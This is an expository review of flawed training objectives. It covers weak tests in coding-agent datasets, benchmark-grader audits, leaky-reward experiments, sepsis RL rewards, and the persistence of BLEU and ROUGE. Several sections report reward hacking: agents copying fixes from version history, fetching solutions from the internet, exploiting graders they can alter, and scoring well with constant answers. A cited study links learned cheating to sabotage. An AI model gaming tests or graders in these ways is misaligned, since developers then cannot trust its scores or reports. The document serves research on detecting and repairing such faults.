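Rajan then applied the comparison to the 5,016 attempts, or trajectories, that Yang and colleagues had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each was included because its patch had passed the tests. Rajan recovered 3,973 patches and found that 280 matched the reference. From the rest, Rajan tested one patch per task in 12 projects and got clear results for 873.

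Of the 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes. A Claude model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

Some of the wrong fixes handled only the exact case in the test. One removed two security checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did, so the fault was in the task.

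All the reviewers were language models, and no person labelled any of the 169 cases. A second model agreed with 56 of the 60 verdicts and marked another 32 patches as wrong, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. Both reviewers and the model that wrote the comparison programs are Claude models, so they may miss the same errors. The 12 projects were not a random sample.

Other training sets had lower figures. In R2E-Gym's training data, the first reviewer judged 5.4% of 485 tested patches to be wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, which NVIDIA released in October 2026, the figure was 2.3% of 384 under a stricter review. Rajan regards the 2.3% as a minimum.

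### Repair tests that reject the right answer

Adding tests can strengthen a weak test suite, but a new test is useful only if the wrong patch fails it and the reference patch passes it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write 111 tests for this purpose. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference patch, the patch failed 65 (61.9%).

Rajan examined six tests that a second model had approved and found that each failed because of an ordinary programming mistake in the test itself, such as importing code from the wrong place or checking for the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding these tests would have blocked the wrong patch, but also every correct one.

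Running a test was more reliable than asking a model to judge whether it worked. The judge classified 92 tests as blocking a wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of these classifications, and only 31 were correct. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Rajan's own software had two bugs that produced no warning. One made the repair program work on the wrong list of patches, so 19 of its 20 targets were not the ones Rajan had verified. Because of the other, the software applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and then ran the tests anyway. Rajan found both bugs by running the repair tests on the actual patches.

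A later version of the system checks every new test against both patches. By November 2026, Rajan had identified 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data, and the system had produced a working test for 290 of them.

### Flaws in the grading system

Even a perfect test suite gives wrong results if an agent can interfere with the grading. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that audits benchmarks for such weaknesses. It analyzes how a benchmark produces its scores, searches for eight types of flaw, and then tries to get full marks without doing any of the tasks.

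BenchJack found 219 flaws in 10 popular benchmarks and earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The most damaging flaws were environments shared by the agent and the grader, and graders that relied on results the agent could alter. In other cases, the agent could access the answers, supplied code that the grader ran, or had more permissions than it needed. The remaining types were loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic, and judge models that could be manipulated by instructions in an answer.

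Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The patches blocked nearly all the original attacks, but the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repair, that share was below 10% on those four, which included SWE-Bench Pro but not SWE-bench Verified.

BenchJack shows what is possible but doesn't establish what models usually do. However, Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that got roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the projects' version history.

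*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a full training run of a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, many of them for coding. During the run, the team examined the model's attempts every one to three days and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

Not all of these fixes concerned rewards. In 49 repositories, for example, the team fixed failures that ended attempts early. But 60 repositories had revealed answers or hidden test names to the model, 34 had wrong grades or broken tasks, and 16 had given substantial credit for a constant answer. (A repository can appear in several categories.)

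Some of the faults were in the public training sets. SWE-rebench V2 listed the hidden tests by name in its feedback. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith left the solution recoverable from the project's version history, and some R2E-Gym tasks had no description.

The team audited the environments before training but first noticed many types of fault in the model's attempts. Fixing one fault could also lead the model to cheat in another way. In OpenSWE, a set of coding tasks, after the team removed the solutions from the project history, 24 of 66 attempts fetched the project's code or the fix from the internet. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

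Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that trivial answers score close to zero, similar to scoring random alarms in anomaly detection. In one graphics task, the expected output was a failure report in 93% of the visible cases of one type. Always reporting failure on cases of that type accounted for about 80% of each of the three best scores, which were between 0.71 and 0.76. The best program that didn't use this shortcut scored 0.37.

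### What repair costs

The repair of SWE-Bench Pro gives some idea of how much human effort it takes to fix a test suite. Two audits, done mainly by language models, flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours judging the flags, about two hours per flagged task, and rejected the flags on 45 tasks. The full repair probably took longer, because engineers had already revised 387 tasks in an earlier round and a final review changed 340 more.

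Dan and colleagues required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference patch added and a hidden test checked. After one engineer revised a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference patch. The team accepted the revision only if this solution passed. This procedure directly tests for false negatives, because it tries a second correct answer.

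The repair did less to address false positives. The engineers didn't write new tests, so they discarded almost every task whose tests they had found too weak. In one example from Dan and colleagues, the tests checked only how a new feature handled errors, so a version that did nothing useful would pass.

Rajan later looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, and found one for 23 of them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, so the tests can still reject every right answer on at most four tasks. That score can't show how many wrong answers the tests would accept.

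Human review this slow isn't practical for the largest training sets. The 404 hours average about 33 minutes for each of the original 731 tasks. At that rate, reviewing SWE-rebench V2's 32,079 tasks would take one person about 17,700 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. By comparison, Yang and colleagues created all 50,137 SWE-smith tasks with about 20 hours of human labour and $1,360.

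Automated checks are far cheaper. Rajan's audit of Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51 and produced a working test for each of the nine wrong fixes it found, though it relied on language models to decide which fixes were wrong.

### A controlled test of leaky rewards

None of these audits measured how much the faulty tests harm a model that trains on them. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, preregistering the main analysis and the threshold for harm. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem.

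Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 of the problems, in two groups of five runs, each 400 steps long. One group used the original tests as the reward, the other used only the additional tests, and everything else was the same. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 new problems, using the more thorough tests.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. They scored 0.20 points lower than the others on the new problems. The 90% confidence interval for this gap ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen as the threshold for harm. The gap was also below the threshold for two other small models.

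Part of the extra reward was legitimate. Zhang audited all 2,821 answers from the Qwen runs that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Only 47.6% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had timed out or had failed because of faults in the additional tests.

The wrong programs may have done little harm because the model was already producing many of the same wrong outputs before training. Their share of the rewarded answers did not grow. When a right and a wrong answer to the same question both pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it doesn't favour the wrong one. The wrong programs also had no obvious trick in common. On the task that produced the most of them, all 55 were different. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues planted a single word that always earned the reward, and their model learned to use it.

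Still, the experiment can't rule out a meaningful loss. Training improved the models by only about 2 points on the new problems, and the upper limit of Zhang's estimate, a gap of 0.75 points, would be more than a third of that gain. In an exploratory analysis, the models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on new problems of the kind that had weak tests, but this result depended on a few problems and did not clearly recur with the other models.

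Zhang's setting was also very different from SWE-Gym or SWE-smith. The models were small, the runs were short, and the problems could be solved in a few lines, with no project history to search and no grading system to interfere with. A larger model has more ways to exploit a fault and more time to find them. Zhang makes no claim beyond this scale. There is some evidence that better tests help in larger projects. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, an October 2026 system whose developers strengthened the tests in R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and a third set and reported better training results.

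Measuring accuracy on new problems may also miss the most serious harm. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments also became more likely to sabotage other work. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, so the experiment couldn't test whether a leaky reward has that effect.

Zhang's method can find weak tests before training, using little compute. It samples 16 answers per task from the untrained model and measures what share of those that pass the original tests fail a second, more thorough set. This share predicted where the model would later earn reward for answers that fail the second set, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But most repository tasks don't have the second set of tests that the method requires.

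## Replication studies that keep the original reward

Replication studies usually keep the original reward and change the random seeds, the code or the data, so they can confirm a published result without checking whether its objective was right. Zhang's experiment on leaky tests, by contrast, compared two groups of models that differed only in their reward.

### Re-running, re-implementing and re-examining

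The racing agent earns 30 points by circling through three checkpoints, but would earn only 15 by finishing the race. If a second team re-ran the original code with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training, the agent would settle near 30 points again. Ten such runs would make the result look very reliable.

The team could also re-implement the method from the paper's description. Suppose the paper states that each checkpoint gives points only once per race, but the original code doesn't record which ones the agent has passed. An agent trained with the new code, which follows the paper, finishes with 15 points, and the mismatch with the published score reveals the implementation error. This works only if the team rewrites the reward as well. If it loads the original environment from a shared library, it reuses the faulty reward.

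A replication team could also re-examine the objective by asking whether an agent that circles should outscore one that finishes the course. The team can do this without training an agent, but it has to judge what the designers wanted.

Bayes' rule shows how little a successful replication says about the objective. Success multiplies the odds that the objective is flawed by

P(success if flawed) / P(success if sound).

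When a second team keeps the original reward, a training method that reached a high score once will probably reach it again, whether or not the score measures the intended behavior. A successful replication is then about equally likely with a sound reward or a flawed one, so it hardly changes the odds that the reward is flawed. It would be stronger evidence of a sound reward if flawed rewards gave less stable results, but an agent can circle for points as repeatably as it can finish the race.

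### Two rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that sepsis became a recurring benchmark because treatment is a series of decisions, the outcomes are serious, and large sets of hospital records are available. Researchers train agents offline on these records because an untrained agent can't experiment on patients.

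Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used the records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. Every four hours, the agent chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward for each step is

r = −0.025U − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

The SOFA score grades organ failure from 0 to 24, and U is 1 if the score is above zero and hasn't changed. Blood lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen. The tanh function maps a change of any size to between −1 and 1. At the end, the agent earns 15 points if the patient survived intensive care and loses 15 if not. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of weights and chose these so that the step rewards would not outweigh the final reward.

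Some problems are visible without training a model. The paper describes the reward as penalising high SOFA scores, but a patient stuck at 20 loses 0.025 points per step, the same as a patient stuck at 1. The reward also gives lactate much more weight than SOFA. If lactate is in the usual unit, mmol/L, a rise of 1 lowers the reward by 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. Since survival and death are 30 points apart, a fall of 1 mmol/L in one step adds as much reward as raising the probability of survival by 1.52/30, or about 5 percentage points (ignoring discounting).

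The lactate term also has a loophole like the one in the bicycle reward. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, it ends where it began, but the agent loses 2.0 points on the rise and gains 4 × 1.52 = 6.1 on the way down. A potential-based reward would have given a net reward of zero. Nobody has shown that an agent learned to exploit this, and the two drugs may not give it enough control over lactate to do so.

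A year later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described the "AI Clinician" in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski and Celi had also worked on the 2017 paper. The new reward was much simpler, with 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and no intermediate rewards. Without discounting, a policy's expected return is 100(2p − 1), where p is the share of patients who survive under it.

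This reward has no lactate loophole, but it scores all survivors the same, however disabled they are. It also scores about three days of treatment by whether the patient is alive after 90 days. Among the MIMIC-III patients, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so about two fifths of the deaths for which the agent lost 100 points came after discharge. The team then tested the policy on new patients from 128 other hospitals. Those records lacked 90-day survival, so the test used hospital deaths, which is a different objective from the one in the original reward.

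### How the formula spread

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) repeats the 2017 formula, the final reward of 15 points and the justification, almost word for word. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same three terms and describes their weights as set by clinicians.

Other papers changed the formula, perhaps not always on purpose. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopts the 2017 constants but prints the lactate weight in front of the SOFA term. Taken literally, this means a one-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by 2 instead of 0.125. The paper also repeats a mistaken description from 2017, that the reward penalises high SOFA and lactate values. No term in the formula depends on how high either one is.

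*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does penalise high SOFA scores, because it replaces U with the score itself. It also raises the weight on changes in SOFA to 1 and the final reward to 25. But its lactate term, as printed, subtracts a value from itself, so it is always zero. Both errors may be typos that never reached the code, but a team that re-implemented either method from the paper alone would still train on a different reward.

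Every reward that uses the full SOFA score has a further problem. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the cardiovascular part of the score depends on the vasopressor dose. Giving the drug can therefore raise the score even while the patient improves. This part of the score runs from 0 to 4, so starting the drug lowers the 2017 reward by at most 0.5 points, but can lower the 2022 version by up to 4.

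Few researchers asked whether these were the right objectives. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) found little earlier work on alternative objectives in critical care or on systematic criteria for choosing a reward. A 2024 position paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, cites the differing rewards in the sepsis papers as a reason to re-evaluate the field.

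### A re-implementation that criticised the reward and kept it

The best-known challenge to the AI Clinician began with an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of giving no drugs to anybody scored higher than the real doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. For *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues asked for the code, didn't receive it for several months, and re-implemented the method themselves. They used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs.

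Jeter and colleagues' agent also scored well, but in one patient's record, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch while the agent advised no treatment. They mainly blamed how the original study grouped patients into 750 states and how it estimated the value of a policy.

That estimate gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Suppose 60 mildly ill patients received no drugs and 95% survived, while 40 severely ill patients received drugs and half survived. Overall, 77% survived, so the doctors' average return is 54. A no-drug policy agrees with the doctors only on the 60 mild cases, so its estimated return is 90. The records contain no severely ill patients who went without drugs, so they can't show how withholding drugs would have affected those patients.

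Jeter and colleagues also criticised the reward, arguing that an agent rewarded only for survival can't learn what the drugs do for blood pressure and may give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. But their experiment kept the rewards of 100 and −100, so it couldn't show whether a different reward would have led the agent to treat the patient with low blood pressure.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues objected that a study with different patients and a different model can't test whether their results are reproducible. They also objected to drawing conclusions from one patient, whose doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. By then they had released their code and counted well over a dozen preprints that used their sepsis dataset.

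The survival reward was defended on medical grounds. In several clinical trials, treatments aimed at short-term targets such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse long-term survival. This is a good reason to prefer survival as the objective, and it also counts against the 2017 reward, which is based on short-term changes in lactate and organ scores.

Their defence of the evaluation is less convincing. They explained that the no-drug policy scored well because the method considered only the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician was different because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. The explanation is probably right, but it means the method can score a dangerous policy above real doctors, and the AI Clinician's own high score came from the same method.

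### Studies that varied the reward

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, took a typical sepsis agent and varied five design choices, one of which was the reward. Their starting point was a reward from another 2018 study. With f as a model's estimate of the patient's risk of dying within 30 days, it is

r = log[f(before)/(1 − f(before))] − log[f(after)/(1 − f(after))].

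Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the first and last estimates, so an agent can't increase its total reward by making a patient worse and then better. The reward still depends on the model's estimates being right. Lu and colleagues compared it with longer-term rewards that combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, but they did not test the 2017 formula.

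The longer-term rewards led to more aggressive treatment and less consistent policies. Under one, the agent gave the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. Part of the difference may come from how the team picked the best of five training runs, since the usual estimate of a policy's value wasn't feasible for these rewards.

Other choices also affected the learned policies. Agents that couldn't see a patient's earlier treatment recommended 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid. Changing only the random seed produced clearly different policies with similar estimated values. Lu and colleagues stressed that they had no ground truth for deciding which choices were best. Their study therefore shows that the reward affects treatment, but it can't establish which reward is wrong.

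By contrast, *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) criticizes the 2017 reward on the basis of its formula. The reward isn't potential-based, so it may change which treatment the agent ranks highest. According to the paper, a reward for survival alone is simpler and harder to get wrong, but it makes learning slower and estimates noisier.

Some of the newest studies also keep the original reward. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to show that agents trained on fixed time steps can cope badly with the irregular timing of real decisions. The usual tests on past records miss this weakness if researchers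 have divided those records into the same steps. In much the same way, a replication that reuses the original study's reward misses that reward's faults.

Other papers focus on the reward. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from recorded decisions. *medR* (2026) builds its reward from potential functions and cites the driving audit by Knox and colleagues.

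The most informative comparison is in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), where Tan, Chan and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the algorithm and its settings fixed. A language model read patients' discharge summaries and rated each course of illness from 1 (rapid, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (good recovery). The team then fitted a reward under which better-rated patients have higher returns.

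Compared with rewards based on outcomes such as death, the new reward was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was similar. A reward that counts only deaths can't be used to distinguish policies that differ in this way. The result comes from past records rather than a patient trial, and the ratings are themselves a substitute for what patients want.

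| Study | What the experiments changed | Treatment of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Jeter and colleagues | Patients, time step, model | Criticised but kept |
| Lu and colleagues | Treatment history, time step, network, seed, reward | Varied, with no way to tell which was better |
| Sun and Tang | Time step | Not varied |
| Tan and colleagues | Reward | Varied and compared on separate outcomes |

Researchers have little incentive to do the last kind of study. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) argue that reward design is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in medicine, and that the field should benchmark and publish it as a contribution in its own right.

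### Replications of deep reinforcement learning

Concern about replication in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* by Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018). They re-ran standard algorithms on simulated robots and varied the random seeds, network designs, training settings and code libraries. As Lu and colleagues recount, the same algorithm could give widely different results depending only on its network's random starting weights. Two averages, each over five runs with identical settings, could look like results from two different algorithms.

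Henderson and colleagues multiplied the reward by a constant, which can change how well an algorithm learns but not which policy is best. They did not ask whether the reward described good walking. Their robots included Hopper, whose software at the time still gave the healthy bonus on the step where the robot fell. Running more seeds or a second implementation of the algorithm would have reproduced that fault every time.

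Keeping the original reward is reasonable in a study of algorithms, which need a common task to be compared. But Booth and colleagues' grid-world results suggest that a replication that changes only the algorithm can fail because the reward was tuned to the original one. Researchers may then wrongly blame the new algorithm.

### Re-evaluations of language models

The attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the clearest example of replications repeating a fault. Several projects saw the same growth in answer length, which seemed to confirm that the model was learning to reason at length. But at least two of them had the same length bias in their code, so the studies were less independent than they looked. Answers also grew without the bias, so the replications were still partly right.

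Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026 changed more than the random seed. Shao and colleagues switched model families and showed that two published gains depended on the model, but they needed a coin-toss reward to show how little of Qwen's improvement depended on correct rewards. A stronger baseline, such as the well-prompted untrained model that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu recommend, can shrink a reported gain even if the reward was sound, so a smaller gain doesn't show that the objective was faulty.

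### Replications that did expose a faulty objective

Some replications have kept the original reward unchanged and found faults in it. Jaeger and colleagues found Roach's traffic-light loophole this way, but they had to look at what the car did and then work out why the reward favored it, because the score alone would not have explained the loophole. The Gym user who reported the missing contact forces did not need to train an agent to find the fault.

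Other teams applied the original score to something that obviously deserved a low one. Kim and colleagues did this with random alarms in anomaly detection. The AI Clinician paper had also included a no-drug policy in its comparison but didn't treat the policy's high score as a warning, as Jeter and colleagues later did. Their re-implementation differed too much from the original to settle whether the original results were reproducible, but their objection to the score required only the published chart and the knowledge that patients in septic shock need treatment.

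In each of these cases, the researchers checked the objective against something it hadn't produced, such as the car's behaviour, a sensor reading or medical knowledge. This is easiest when anybody can recognise a bad result. For sepsis, doctors themselves disagree about the right doses, so a re-analysis can rule out a reward that favours treating nobody but can't easily show which of two plausible rewards is better. Komorowski and colleagues accept that their system needs prospective testing before doctors use it. Such a trial would measure what happens to patients, whichever reward the agent was trained on.

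## How citation and comparison keep a flawed measure in use

Most papers aren't replications, but they inherit objectives in much the same way, by reusing the measures and software of earlier papers. The best-documented examples are in research on summarizing and translating text.

### Summaries scored by shared words

ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, measures how much of a computer-written summary's wording also appears in a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Papers usually report an F1, which combines precision and recall, as it does in anomaly detection.

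Suppose the reference summary is "the court rejected the appeal". The summary "the court allowed the appeal" shares four of its five words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.8, although it reports the opposite outcome. "Judges turned down the challenge" is correct but shares only one word, so it scores 0.2.

Such cases might average out over thousands of summaries, but in *why is rouge so popular*, Reiter (2022) knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful summaries are in practice. In a student project Reiter describes, ROUGE predicted usefulness poorly. It was still the most common score in summarization papers at a leading language conference in 2024.

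The software used to compute ROUGE adds its own errors. Grusky's 2023 review, *Rogue Scores*, covered more than 2,000 papers that reported ROUGE. Only about a fifth gave enough detail to reproduce the scores, which depend on settings such as whether "rejects" and "rejected" count as the same word. About three quarters of the citations to scoring software were to packages with scoring errors. As a worst case, Grusky chose a faulty package for its effect and used it to score a trivial method that copies the first three sentences of a news article. The method appeared to beat the best published models. Most papers don't name their software, so nobody can tell which published scores are wrong.

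### A decade of translation papers

BLEU, introduced in 2002, measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human translation of the same text. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers that compared translation systems at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used it to judge quality without any other score or human judges. In 2019 and 2020, that share was 82.1%.

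Researchers proposed at least 108 alternative scores in the same decade and showed that they agreed better with human judgement. At the conferences, 89% of these scores never appeared in a translation paper other than the one that introduced them. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) later found BLEU in 341 of 345 recent papers, again 98.8%, and COMET, a newer score based on a neural network, in 36.

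Marie and colleagues assume that researchers keep BLEU largely to compare their results with earlier work. But many of the comparisons are unsound, because a BLEU score depends on how the software prepares the text before counting, and nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores from previous papers. The table shows scores for two systems from a 2020 translation contest, with the same translations in every row.

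| Preparation of the text | Japanese to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Standardised punctuation, words split aggressively | 27.8 | 39.5 |

Preparation alone changed the system's Japanese-to-English score by 2.3 points. The system ranked above it in the contest led by only 1.1 BLEU points. Both the human judges and chrF, a score that compares characters instead of words, ranked the lower-placed system first.

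The program SacreBLEU, released in 2018, standardizes the text preparation and prints a code for the settings, so two scores with the same code are comparable. Few papers in the audit used it. Comparability is a good reason to share a procedure, but two papers that both report "BLEU" may have used different ones.

### A citation in place of a reason

A citation to the original BLEU or ROUGE paper shows where the formula came from, but not why it suits the new task. Readers may still treat the citation as a justification. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) argues that a research community that adopts a benchmark implicitly endorses it as a meaningful version of the problem. Researchers then have a reason to choose a recognised benchmark, because it makes their own work look legitimate.

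A long record of use can be weak evidence that a measure is suitable. If one group chooses a measure and 200 later papers copy it to keep their results comparable, only one group may ever have considered whether it was suitable. One of the sepsis papers copied its justification from an earlier paper.

Authors who leave out the usual measure may have to defend the choice. Marie and colleagues quote a conference reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a different score instead of BLEU. This single example doesn't show how often reviewers react this way.

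*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) acknowledges research on BLEU's limitations but uses the score for comparability, and notes that its near-universal use has created a valuable historical record. Every paper that reports BLEU for this reason adds to that record, so a later paper that switches to another measure gives up comparison with more earlier results.

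Convenience also affects which measures get reused, as with the default settings in training libraries. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models and found that only 39% ran without changes to the code. Those that did run were cited more, as were those by prominent authors, but standard measures of code quality had no clear relation to citations. The sample is small, and prominence or working code may not have caused the extra citations. Still, the pattern is consistent with researchers choosing benchmarks that are easy to run and seldom inspecting the code.

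### How few datasets a field relies on

Koch and colleagues measured concentration using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets. For each of 133 tasks, such as image generation, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use).

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly researchers use the datasets for a task. It is 0 if they use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020, the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if researchers used one of them 17 times and each of the others twice. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though by less in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions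 accounted for more than half of all use.

Researchers also borrowed heavily from datasets made for other tasks. Borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of use in half of the research communities, and for 71.9% in computer vision. Only 7.49% of image-generation papers used a dataset made for image generation. Most communities had created more datasets than they had imported, so a lack of purpose-built datasets can't fully explain the borrowing.

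Researchers can borrow a measure that suited its first use and apply it where it doesn't fit, as happened with point adjustment. But Koch and colleagues stress that borrowing isn't a fault in itself, and they didn't check whether the borrowed datasets suited their new tasks. A dataset is also only part of an objective, although a benchmark usually includes a scoring rule.

In research on educational data, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 67.4% of the 172 datasets in its sample of papers had been published before. But even a dominant benchmark can decline in use. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), use of the image collection ImageNet peaked in 2022, while use of mathematics and reasoning tests for language models rose sharply from 2023. It attributes the peak to saturation. A field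 has an obvious reason to leave a benchmark when new methods can no longer improve on it, but scores on a flawed measure can keep improving for years.

### Whether published criticism reduces use

The best measurements of how criticism affects citation come from other sciences. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 published letters from prominent journals, each criticising a particular paper. They found no evidence that a letter changed how often other researchers cited the paper it criticised, possibly because few people noticed the letters, which received only a small fraction of the citations that the criticised papers did.

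*In science "there is no bad publicity"* (Radicchi, 2012) found that criticised papers had more citations than others. Critics tend to choose papers that are already prominent, so this doesn't mean that criticism increases citations.

More serious events, such as a failed replication or a retraction, do reduce citations. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied 228 papers whose results other teams had failed to reproduce, and estimated that citations fell by 14% on average. Retraction cuts citations to less than half, according to *Self-correction in science*.

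In machine learning, withdrawing a dataset may not stop people from using copies of it. The creators of DukeMTMC, a dataset for recognising people, withdrew it after ethical objections. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (Dodds, 2020) reports that it then appeared in more than 135 papers, 116 of which used datasets derived from it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers citing DukeMTMC and two similar datasets, and also identified derived datasets and models as a source of ethical problems. Similarly, a reward or loss function that programmers have copied into several libraries can stay in use after the original is corrected.

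None of these studies measured what happens to a flawed objective after it is criticized. Citations are an imperfect guide, because an author may cite a paper to reject it, and others cite the criticism of point adjustment but keep using the rule. BLEU is the closest case with figures. Researchers had documented its limitations by 2006, yet close to 99% of translation papers used it throughout the following decade. There is no comparison group to show how many would have used it without the criticism, but the share could hardly have been much higher.

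### A model in which careless methods spread

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, show how poor methods could survive criticism even if every scientist were honest. In their model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten new ones is true. Each laboratory has a power W, which is its probability of confirming a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Its probability of wrongly confirming a false hypothesis is

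α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

More effort therefore means fewer errors, but it also slows the laboratory down. In each round, a laboratory starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another ten randomly chosen laboratories founds a new one, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

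Without replication, a laboratory publishes h × (0.1W + 0.9α) papers per round on average. If W is 0.8, this gives:

| Effort | Probability of confirming a false hypothesis | Papers per round | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as much as one with an effort of 75, so it is more likely to pass on its methods. In the simulations with constant power, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

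Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, under conditions that favored it. Journals published every replication, which earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that finding had earned. This slowed the decline in effort, but even when half of all studies were replications, effort eventually fell to its minimum. The most successful laboratories were careless ones that escaped detection by luck.

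"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) draws on 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average probability of detecting a small effect was 0.24 and had not risen over that period, despite repeated appeals for larger studies.

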